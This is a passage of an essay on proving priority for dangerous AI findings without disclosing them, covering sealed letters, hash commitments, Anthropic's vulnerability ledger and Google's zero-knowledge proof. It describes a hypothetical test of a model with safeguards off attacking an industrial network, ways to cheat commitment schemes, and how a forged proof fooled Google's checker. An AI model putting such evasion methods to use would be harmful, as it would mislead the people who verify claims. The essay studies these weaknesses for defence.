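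Cohen and Ishii (2006), in *Competition, innovation and racing for priority*, did not find that advantage either. In their account, the old rule helped established companies that wanted to delay filing, because a company that lost the race to the Patent Office could still win the patent by proving it had invented first. A sealed notice could similarly encourage AI companies to delay, because a company that can claim priority whenever a rival announces has one less reason to announce anything itself.

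### Priority among scientists

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Robert Merton gave the standard explanation of why scientists credit whoever publishes first. A scientist who publishes gives up control of the discovery, since anyone may use it, and keeps little except recognition for having made it. Recognition is in effect the reward for sharing, so on this view a scientist who keeps a result secret has not yet earned it.

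Merton had earlier used Henry Cavendish as an example. Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English physicist, left much of his best work unpublished. His notebooks show that he found the law of electrical force before Coulomb and a version of Ohm's law before Ohm. James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's electrical papers in 1879, and historians accept that Cavendish was earlier, but the laws are still called Coulomb's and Ohm's. Some scientific academies accepted sealed letters as evidence of a date, so unpublished claims to priority have had some standing in science, though much less than published ones.

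*Scooped!*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, measures the penalty for coming second. It uses the Protein Data Bank, an archive in which biologists deposit the structures of proteins. The archive records the date of each deposit and can keep the structure confidential until the team publishes. Hill and Stein could therefore find cases in which two teams had independently worked out the same structure, and the second had deposited its version before the first team's became public, so neither could have copied the other's deposit. The dates also let them identify which project had been overtaken.

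The scooped teams were slightly less likely to publish at all and about 18% less likely to get into a leading journal, and they received about a fifth fewer citations. The loss is real but smaller than the biologists Hill and Stein surveyed had expected, and the race is far from winner-takes-all. The findings may not apply well to A, however, because most of the scooped biologists still published their work and got credit for confirming the result, whereas A wants credit for something it will not publish. Protein structures are also unusually easy to compare, unlike tests of a model's ability to attack a network.

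### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 two groups argued publicly over credit for results about the equations of fluid flow. Neither result was dangerous, but both groups had done important work in private, so the case illustrates what a sealed notice could have settled.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without viscosity. Mathematicians may study either set of equations with an outside force pushing the fluid (the forced case) or without one (the unforced case).

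Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using several AI models, including OpenAI's, to attack these problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) give these dates:

| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Have a computer-checked proof of blowup for forced Euler | |
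| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | | AI agents find a proof of blowup for forced Navier–Stokes |
| 6 September | | Finishes the computer check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Publish shortly before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof |

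It is largely agreed who was first, so the four rules aren't needed to decide it. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on forced Euler, and claims Navier–Stokes and a separate result on unforced Euler. The pair said at the time that they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, not for the prize problem itself.

The argument is about whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's. Buckmaster said that news of their progress had reached OpenAI, and that OpenAI then pursued the same approach. He and Alpöge had also been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI staff told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again whether it had been trained on the pair's sessions, he got no answer. He wrote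 that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, but says it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It had given different groups of agents every version of the prize problem, including the versions in which the fluid never blows up. At first it said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a day later OpenAI called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the proof of 22 August, but the pair had been working on the project for about a year.

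The two sides' methods don't settle the question either. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that its Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's. Its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But two groups that start from the same papers may well end up with similar proofs. The European Mathematical Society (2026) points out that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had already suggested, and the pair had also built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

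Dated private records could have settled some of this. If OpenAI had disputed what the pair had before it began, a sealed copy of the 22 August proof would have shown exactly what they had. OpenAI's message logs could show when its staff first heard the rumour and how much detail it contained. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the rumour came from the internet, but the mathematician Peter Woit could find no public trace of it before 4 September. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) called on OpenAI to disclose which agents and training data it had used, and what prompts it gave the agents and when.

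Dates can also rule out influence. If OpenAI could show that all of the model's training data was older than the pair's project, the model could not have learned from their drafts. But OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, six days after the pair had their proof, so the known dates make influence possible but not likely. Woit expected priority to be hard to settle because it now involves training data. Even with a complete set of prompts, no one could tell which of the millions of documents behind a model had contributed to an idea.

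Dated records also wouldn't show how much the rumour itself helped. OpenAI says it started work because it had heard that somebody else had succeeded. Learning that a famous problem has been solved is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it, even if the rumour contains no mathematics. This kind of influence predates AI. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor described someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher elsewhere, saw that researcher post a similar result not long afterwards, and couldn't do much about it.

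Part of the dispute was over who deserved a share of the credit, which dates could not settle. OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author. According to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, Bubeck explained that he "could not consider Levent to be an independent academic" once he learned that the pair had used Anthropic's models.

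Patent lawyers would recognise the main dispute. They distinguish priority (who invented something first) from derivation (whether one party got the invention from the other). A's sealed notice would be good evidence of priority but almost no evidence of derivation. B can invoke the concealment rule against A only if B reached the result independently, so B has as much reason as A to keep dated records of its own work.

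## Proving a date without showing the content

The French Academy of Sciences has kept dated secret records since 1735. An author writes down a discovery, seals it in an envelope and deposits it with the Academy, which registers the date without looking inside. If someone else later announces the same discovery, the author can ask the Academy to open the envelope. By 2012 the Academy had received more than 18,000 envelopes, according to Pour la Science (2013).

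### The Academy's sealed letters

Mathematicians left sealed packets at the Academy even before 1735. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged his colleagues to find the curve along which an object slides fastest from one point to another. The Marquis de l'Hôpital left a sealed solution with the Academy's secretary in March 1697 and opened it four weeks later. In 1701 Johann deposited his own sealed solution to a problem set by his brother and rival Jakob, and asked the Academy to keep it closed until Jakob's solution had appeared. The packet did not help Johann much because his solution was wrong, but Developer A would want much the same arrangement.

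Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the Academy writes the date and a serial number on the envelope of each sealed letter, in a register and on the author's receipt. The stated purpose is to establish a definite date for the discoveries that the letters are "supposed to contain". The Academy doesn't check the contents when it accepts a letter. Authors can take a letter back unopened or, after two years, ask a commission to open and read it. Their heirs can have it opened but can't withdraw it. The Academy may open any letter after 100 years. It set up the commission in 1976 to deal with the letters that had accumulated.

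Some early depositors probably hoped to protect an invention commercially. But under a French law of 1844, a sealed letter deposited with a learned society did not establish priority over a patent if the society opened it after the patent application. A's sealed notice would have lost to B's patent in Paris in 1844, as it would in Washington today. Even so, the Academy received about 95 letters a year between 1830 and 1983, compared with about six a year in the century before, so most depositors can't have been seeking patent rights.

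Some depositors wanted scientific credit, and a few got it. In December 1846 the American Charles Jackson sent the Academy a letter about how breathing ether made dental patients insensible. The Academy opened the letter the next month and later relied on it in awarding prizes to both Jackson and his rival, William Morton. Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville deposited two letters in 1857 about a machine that recorded the human voice as a visible trace. According to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*, he had them opened in 1860, once he realised that others were working in the same field, and people now recognise him as the first to record sound mechanically.

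Others used the letters to keep military knowledge from foreigners. In 1885 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey deposited a method of training soldiers to shoot at moving targets, which he meant only for the French army. The physicist Frédéric Joliot later sealed a letter on nuclear fission.

Most authors never asked for their letters back or had them opened, probably because no rival appeared. In February 1940, while serving in the French army, the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin deposited his work on the equation that governs randomly moving particles. He died a few months later. The Academy opened the letter in 2000, with his brother's permission. Mathematicians then recognised Doeblin as a pioneer, but nobody had been able to use his results for 60 years.

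A letter could also be right but leave out the hard part. In 1901 Charles Bertolus proposed making light-bulb filaments from metals such as tungsten, which could run hotter than carbon and so give more light. Manufacturers did this within a few years. But tungsten is brittle, and Bertolus did not say how to make a thin wire from it, which was the main difficulty. His letter was good evidence that he had the idea in 1901, but not that he could make the lamp.

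### Blondlot's N-rays

In March 1903 René Blondlot, a physics professor in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. N-rays do not exist. Blondlot and his assistant looked for them by watching a faintly glowing screen for a slight brightening, and laboratories in England and Germany could not reproduce the effect. The American physicist Robert Wood went to Nancy to investigate. He secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed to work, and the assistant still reported seeing the rays. When Wood put the prism back, the assistant thought he was removing it, and on the next trial reported seeing nothing. Wood published his account in *Nature* in September 1904, and interest in N-rays soon collapsed. By then, scientists had published more than 300 articles about them.

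Blondlot presented 14 notes on N-rays to the Academy in 1903 and 1904. For four of them, he had deposited a sealed letter with a very similar title weeks or months earlier. Other researchers also sealed letters about N-rays, a few as late as 1905. Nobody ever asked to open any of these letters, because N-rays were soon discredited. The dates on Blondlot's letters were as good as the date on Jackson's, and he could have used them to prove his priority over a rival even though N-rays don't exist.

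### Hash commitments

A depositor has to trust the Academy to keep the envelope closed, not lose it, and record the date honestly. A hash commitment removes the first two worries, because the filer never hands the document over.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-3-512, a standard one, produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. The same document always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. To commit to a document *m*, the filer chooses a long random number *r*, called a nonce, and computes

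c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The filer publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* secret. To open the commitment, the filer publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*.

A useful commitment is both hiding and binding. It is hiding if *c* reveals nothing about the document. Suppose A writes two documents, commits to one chosen by coin toss, and shows B both documents and *c*. If the commitment is hiding, B can do no better than guess which one A chose. A commitment is binding if A can't later find a different document and nonce that produce the same *c*. Otherwise, A could commit to one result in March and claim in June to have committed to another.

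Both properties depend on the limits of computers. There are far more possible documents than hashes, so other documents with the same hash must exist, but nobody can find them. Carlini and colleagues, who published a set of 224-bit hashes in April 2026, explained both properties by the difficulty of working backwards from a hash to a document that produces it, which takes about 2^224 attempts for a 224-bit hash. Binding needs slightly more than this, because a dishonest filer can prepare both documents in advance and needs only some pair that match. Finding a pair takes about 2^112 attempts, which would take about 160 million years on a machine that made a billion billion attempts a second. With a 64-bit hash, a laptop could find a matching pair in an hour or so, and A could wait until June to choose which of the two documents to say it had filed.

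Here is how A might use a commitment for its test. On 1 March it writes a short record:

> Developer A. Model version 4.1, safeguards off. Simulated industrial network 7. 20 trials run, 14 successes.

A adds a nonce to its record, computes the hash of the two together and publishes the hash. When B announces its own result in June, A publishes the record and the nonce. If A has changed a 14 in the record to 17 in the meantime, the hash won't match the one it published earlier.

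This record leaves out the network's design, the attack tools and the logs. To commit to those too without having to publish them in June, A can hash each part separately, with its own nonce, and list the hashes in the main record. In June A can open the main record and leave the logs sealed. It can't alter the logs afterwards, and an auditor who later sees them can confirm that they are the ones from March. Everyone else knows only that A had some file on that date. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes establish more about a file that stays sealed.

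### Why the record needs a nonce

Suppose A leaves out the nonce and hashes a plain statement such as "Model X succeeded at task Y in 70% of trials". An outsider can then discover the statement without breaking the hash function, by hashing every statement A might plausibly have made and checking which hash matches A's.

For 30 well-known models, 200 capabilities that people worry about, and whole-number scores from 0% to 100%, there are

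30 × 200 × 101 = 606,000

possible statements. A laptop can hash about a million short texts a second, so it would find A's secret almost at once. Adding the date to the statement wouldn't help much. With 365 possible dates there are about 221 million statements, which would take the same laptop less than four minutes.

A 256-bit nonce solves the problem, because the outsider would have to try about 10^77 nonces with each statement. A has to keep the nonce as carefully as the document, since it needs both to open the commitment. A also needs a new nonce for every notice. If it used the same one twice, opening the first notice would reveal the nonce and let anyone start guessing the contents of the second.

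### Who supplies the date

A hash shows that a document has not changed, but it doesn't show when anyone wrote it. In June, A could type "1 March" at the top of a document and hash it then. To prove that the document existed by 1 March, somebody outside A has to have seen the hash by that date.

The simplest method is to print the document's hash in a newspaper. A more convenient one is a timestamp service, which adds the time to the hash and digitally signs the two together. The service never sees the document. A document's owner could still bribe the service to backdate an entry, so a careful service includes the hash of each entry in the next one and publishes the latest hash somewhere it can't alter. To insert a false entry for March, the service would then have to change every later entry, including those that other people have already copied. Public blockchains can date documents in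 much the same way.

A should also put its own name in the document. Otherwise B could copy A's hash from the public list and file it too. Once A revealed the document and nonce to open its notice, B could use them to open the copy.

A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date. This limited what Louis Pasteur could prove with his last sealed letter. An Austrian team published its work on a silkworm disease on 15 July 1869. Pasteur read it on 20 July, hurriedly wrote a point-by-point reply, and deposited the reply under seal with the Academy on 26 July to avoid any argument over priority. The seal proved that he had his conclusions by 26 July, but not how much he had known before reading the Austrians' work, which by then had been public for 11 days.

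An auditor would face the same difficulty with an AI company. If the company filed a notice on 1 March, it knew about the danger by then, but it may have known since January. The company could include that morning's share prices to prove that it did not write the document earlier, but that wouldn't prove the knowledge was new.

### Filing every possible answer

A filer can follow every step described so far and still cheat. Suppose a company that has run no tests wants to appear ahead. It picks ten yes-or-no questions about what AI models will be able to do by the end of the year, which have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. It writes a notice for each combination, claiming to have established those answers, and files all 1,024 with separate nonces and accurate timestamps. In December, after other people's tests have settled the questions, it opens the one notice whose answers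 are all correct.

That notice would pass every check, since the date is genuine and nobody has altered the document. The other 1,023 stay sealed, and because the commitments hide their contents, nobody can see that the notices contradict one another. A cheat who wanted to claim A's particular result would need only 21 notices, one for each possible number of successes in 20 trials.

Filing every possible answer works only when the filer can list the answers in advance. Test scores are vulnerable because there are only 606,000 possible statements, and a cheat can file them all. They need a nonce for the same reason, since an outsider could otherwise hash every statement and find the match. A working attack on a particular program is much safer because nobody can write out every possible attack beforehand.

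There are several possible remedies, and most have an obvious weakness.

- Charge a fee. At the old caveat fee of $10, the full set would have cost $10,240, which would have stopped Meucci but would not stop an AI company.
- Limit the number of filings. The Academy of Sciences accepts no more than two letters a year from any author. That suits individuals better than a company with hundreds of genuine findings, and a company could get round it by filing through subsidiaries.
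- Publish how many notices each filer has made, and never delete any. A company that opened one notice out of 1,024 would then convince nobody. This works only if everyone has to use the same register, since a cheat could otherwise spread its notices over many websites and names.
- Require the filer to open every notice by a fixed date, or get credit for none of them.
- Require logs of the test inside each notice. A cheat would have to invent 1,024 sets of logs. AI models can now write plausible ones cheaply, so somebody would have to inspect them.

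Compulsory opening is the strongest remedy, and it can keep dangerous material sealed if the filer has hashed the parts separately. A could open the line that gives its score and leave the network design and the attack logs sealed. If A had filed contradictory notices, the score lines alone would expose them. Combined with a public count, this would probably stop most cheating, though A would have to accept that its score becomes public on a date it can't choose later.

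### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has used hash commitments on a large scale since April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the details of unfixed flaws made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of reports and attack programs that they said they held. These included attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and a flaw in software that runs virtual machines. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They noted in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

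Anthropic promised to open every hash on the list. Covering the whole list matters more than the cryptography, because readers could count the hashes and notice if Anthropic opened only the impressive ones.

On 22 May Anthropic replaced this handful of hashes with a public ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes each entry as the SHA-3-512 hash of a structured document about one flaw. The document gives the name of the project, the exact version and location of the faulty code, the time of discovery, a description, technical details, and the steps for reproducing the problem. Anthropic fixes the order of the fields and allows no spaces between them, since a stray space would change the hash. The document includes a hash of the program that demonstrates the attack, but not the program itself, so Anthropic can publish the document while keeping the working attack secret.

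The ledger reveals each finding in stages.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic reports the flaw | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the discovery date and ratings of severity |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and, normally, the full hashed document |

The disclosure window has normally been 90 days, though Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it to 30 or 45 days for flaws reported from January 2027.

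Anthropic's list of hashed fields does not include a nonce. The omission hardly matters for a full report, because an outsider would have to guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word. It would matter more for a report with most of its fields blank. If a developer copied this format for bare test scores, an outsider could discover the scores by guessing.

The hashed document includes the severity rating that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave the flaw, so binding also applies to that rating. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic can't later lower Claude's ratings to make the model look better calibrated, because the hashes would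 no longer match.

### Withdrawn and duplicate entries

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, gives these counts:

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

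The number of fixes differs between the dashboard's main page and the ledger. Anthropic (2026) says on the main page that it has reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and that 629 now have patches, almost three times the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Garrity found a similar gap in September and could not reconcile the figures.

Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that it entered twice itself, and it marks a finding as withdrawn if somebody else had already reported the problem. The jump in duplicates is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's record-keeping than about other researchers finding the same flaws first, which is how VulnCheck interprets it. Only somebody who could read the reports, rather than just their hashes, could have spotted the duplicates, because two reports of the same flaw in slightly different words have hashes with nothing in common.

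Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, which is the right rule for preventing selective opening. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date, crossed out. The entry may have been a mistake, a known problem, or a sound report that Anthropic edited and filed again under a new hash. The contents of unrevealed duplicates also stay hidden. Withdrawn and duplicate entries make up 28% of the ledger, so outsiders may never learn what a large share of the hashes referred to. There is no sign that Anthropic is using withdrawals or duplicates to hide wrong guesses, and its reports are too detailed for the many-filings trick. In a register of test scores, however, someone could cheat by withdrawing 1,023 notices and claiming they were clerical errors.

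### Where the ledger's dates come from

The ledger's weakest part is its commitment dates, which a priority claim would depend on. When the ledger opened in May, Anthropic said that the hashes allowed a finding's commitment date to "be proved". According to the current page, however, the date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it.

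An outsider can therefore rely only on the day the hash appeared in public. This makes little difference for the newest entries. The most recent one in the 2 November update has a commitment date of 1 November. But Anthropic adds entries in large batches, and according to Garrity the ledger received no update between 22 May and the beginning of September. If Anthropic dated a finding 1 June and first listed it in September, the public would have only the company's word for those three months, which is as long as A's whole lead over B.

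Garrity counted 18 flaws for which the maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported them. His earlier review, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic may have found some of these flaws first and been slow to report them, but its own dates aren't enough to establish whether it did.

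This would be easy to fix. Anthropic already publishes a hash of the data behind each version of its dashboard. If it also sent a hash of the whole ledger to an independent timestamp service every day, a single timestamp would date every entry, including unpublished ones.

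## Checking a sealed claim and what the claim gives away

A correctly dated notice can still be false, as Blondlot's letters on N-rays were. If Developer A wants people to believe that its model can take over an industrial network, it must let someone check the claim. But anyone convinced by the check learns that a model can do this, and the more A shows them, the more it may help rivals and attackers.

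The most ambitious solution to this problem is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In March 2026 Google used one to announce a way for future quantum computers to break a common kind of encryption with fewer resources, while keeping the method secret. Within about two months, a security company had forged a better-looking proof and a French researcher had built matching circuits of his own.

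### Google's announcement

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. A Bitcoin wallet's owner has a private key, which is a secret number that authorises payments, and a public key that other people may see. An ordinary computer can easily calculate the public key from the private one but has no practical way to do the reverse. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. No such machine exists yet, so people who plan defences want to know how large it would have to be. They mainly count logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

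*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) announced two quantum circuits for attacking the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The previous circuit with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimated that a machine running the new circuits could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money before then.

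Google's quantum researchers had previously published such circuits in full. Craig Gidney, who found the main improvement around mid-2025, planned to publish this one too. He writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that this time he met objections, and that the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise.

Google had a reasonable case for withholding the circuits. Babbush and colleagues argued that publishing them could help attackers, but that silence about the resources an attack needs would also be dangerous, because people who overestimate them may put off changing their encryption. A software company can often fix a flaw in a few months, but replacing a whole currency's cryptography takes much longer, so they thought a longer period of secrecy was justified. They also needed some evidence for their figures, because a false alarm could damage a currency whose value depends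 on public confidence. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), by two of the team's leaders, says that Google consulted the US government and urges other researchers to use the same approach.

### What Google proved

The proof covers point addition, an operation on two points of the curve that accounts for nearly all of the attack's computation. Google wrote and published a program that checks point-addition circuits, and ran it on its secret circuits inside SP1, a tool that generates proofs that programs ran correctly.

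Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the tool with a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof convinces a reader that somebody ran the program on two numbers that add up to 5, but the reader can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case the secret input is a circuit, and the program does four things with it:

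1. It computes the circuit's hash and makes the hash public.
2. It feeds the circuit into a random-number generator to produce 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops if it finds an error.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and stops if either count is over the stated limit.

An ordinary computer can run the simulation because Google used only circuits of a type that is easy to simulate. A valid proof shows that the program ran to the end. If the program has no faults, Google must have a circuit that matches the hash, stays within the limits and gave the right answer on all 9,024 inputs. The limits were 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and they were 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates for the other.

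Nobody could test every possible input, but a sample is enough to rule out a high error rate. If a circuit gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 independent tests would be

0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^−130,

or less than one in a billion billion billion billion. Google could not choose easy inputs either, because they come from the circuit itself, and any change to the circuit changes all of them. A circuit that is right 99% of the time is good enough, since Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions go wrong.

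The cost of the whole attack follows from the cost of one addition. The algorithm works through two 256-bit numbers, 16 bits at a time, which takes 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four. Each addition also needs three look-ups in a table of 2^16 entries. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates,

which is within the 90 million that Google announced. The same sum for the other circuit gives about 64 million. Each full attack also needs 16 more qubits than a single addition.

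### What Google did not prove

Readers have to make that last calculation themselves or trust Google's. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof would not reveal an error in any other part of the attack. This is a small gap because the other parts use standard published methods. The nine-minute estimate is much less certain because it depends on a machine with nearly 500,000 physical qubits, all working as well as the best ones in today's small devices.

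The proof also allows a version of the many-filings trick. Suppose a circuit fails on 0.1% of inputs. Its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is about one in 8,300, but its designer can add a meaningless instruction, which produces a new set of test inputs, and try again until it passes. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, describe a public contest to improve point-addition circuits, which also used 9,024 tests generated from each circuit. About half of the changes they audited included such a retry. Retries don't threaten Google's claim, which was only that the circuits are right at least 99% of the time. But they would be a serious problem for Developer A, because a model that succeeds half the time will score 14 or more out of 20 in about one batch of 17, and a proof about A's best batch would not reveal the other 16.

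Symbolic Software's broader complaint is that outsiders can use the proof to confirm one statement that Google chose, but not to study the circuit, improve it or look for mistakes that Google did not think of. Symbolic Software still called the evidence strong, though not conclusive, and advised all its clients to design new systems with encryption that resists quantum computers. The proof was therefore good enough to serve as a warning, at least for a reader who would lose little by acting on a false alarm.

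### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The proof passed Google's published check. Keegan Ryan, who made it, had found mistakes in Google's checking program rather than a better circuit.

To save computing time, the program did not check that the secret file contained only valid instructions. Ryan put in invalid ones that made the simulator carry out gates without counting them. His circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also allowed the same qubit to be both an input and the output of a gate, which made it possible to erase a qubit. Ordinary gates in a real quantum circuit can't do that, because they have to be reversible. Once he could erase qubits, Ryan could build most of the calculation from ordinary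 computer logic.

The cryptography correctly established that Google's program had run to the end, but the program had accepted a fake circuit. Ryan chose to report zero gates, which nobody would believe, but he could have claimed a plausible two million. Google repaired the program and its proof, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Ryan could find the mistakes because Google had published the program with good instructions. He concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but shift it from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

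Google's revised paper of 17 April gives new hashes for both circuits, because Google had changed which version of the files it hashed. Google says the circuits are the same. Outsiders can't confirm this from the hashes, though they could if Google published the circuits. Until then, a sceptic could fairly say that the reliable proof dates from April, not March.

Google's proof will eventually stop being reliable too. It relies on elliptic curves, so somebody with a large quantum computer could forge it even if the program had no mistakes.

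### How the secret came out

On 1 June 2026 Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, on matching Google's circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes his circuits in full, and he published the code. The circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. He tested them on 10,000 random inputs. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counted 63 days between the two announcements.

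Google had already published the main idea. The hard part of point addition is a kind of division, which earlier circuits did with a version of Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers. Those circuits needed a lot of memory because a quantum circuit can't simply delete its intermediate results. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, October 2025) described a way to save space. The circuit runs Euclid's algorithm but records only the choice made at each step. It then replays those choices on a second number, which does the multiplication or division directly, and runs the first stage backwards to clear the record.

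That paper was about a different problem, but its abstract mentioned that the technique would help Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms, the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography depends on. Several of its authors, including Gidney, also worked on the secret circuits. A later revision confirms that those circuits adapted the same technique.

Google's March paper also helped Schrottenloher. Babbush and colleagues had acknowledged in it that their proof revealed two facts about the design, though they thought neither would surprise an expert. They also disclosed that the circuits needed about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key. Schrottenloher notes that the paper made the overall structure of the attack explicit, so he knew which approach could reach Google's figures. He still had to work out the arithmetic, including shortcuts that he believes nobody had described before.

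The table compares the circuits for a single point addition.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Forged proof, as reported | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Public contest, version suited to the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

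Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, because anyone could read Google's earlier papers and combine the ideas. A developer that files a sealed notice should therefore check what it has already published, since an earlier paper may explain most of the method even if the hash is impossible to break.

Google's secret lasted only two months, but the proof succeeded as a priority claim. Schrottenloher presented his circuits as a match for Google's, and no one seems to have disputed that Google was first.

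### Gidney's three objections

Gidney concluded that "we should just publish openly". He thought proofs like Google's would fail even without the earlier papers, for three reasons.

One is attention, because announcing a solution and refusing to share it makes people curious. Quantum computing is such a small field that he thought wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest that Long and colleagues describe attracted more than 100 participants, who worked with AI agents. By 26 July, their best circuit's score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, was less than half that of Google's. The contest's rules made the task somewhat easier, but a version adapted to the full attack also used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits. This is good evidence that the announcement attracted many people to the problem,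 but weaker evidence against secrecy, because a threat to Bitcoin would have attracted many people anyway, and the contestants built on designs that other people had published openly.

Another objection is that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. More recently, OpenAI began its work on the Navier–Stokes equations after a rumour that somebody else had succeeded. Google revealed more than a rumour would have, because it published how many qubits and gates its solution needed.

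The last objection is that a proof identifies the people who know the secret, and a criminal or a government could threaten them into revealing it. Gidney thought it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof in a world where large quantum computers already existed. Nobody could yet use the circuits in 2026, so Google took little risk by publishing its proof, but it also gained little by hiding the circuits.

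Trail of Bits adds that a zero-knowledge proof can show defenders that they need to act, but it doesn't replace the technical details they eventually get from coordinated disclosure.

### Which objections apply to which findings

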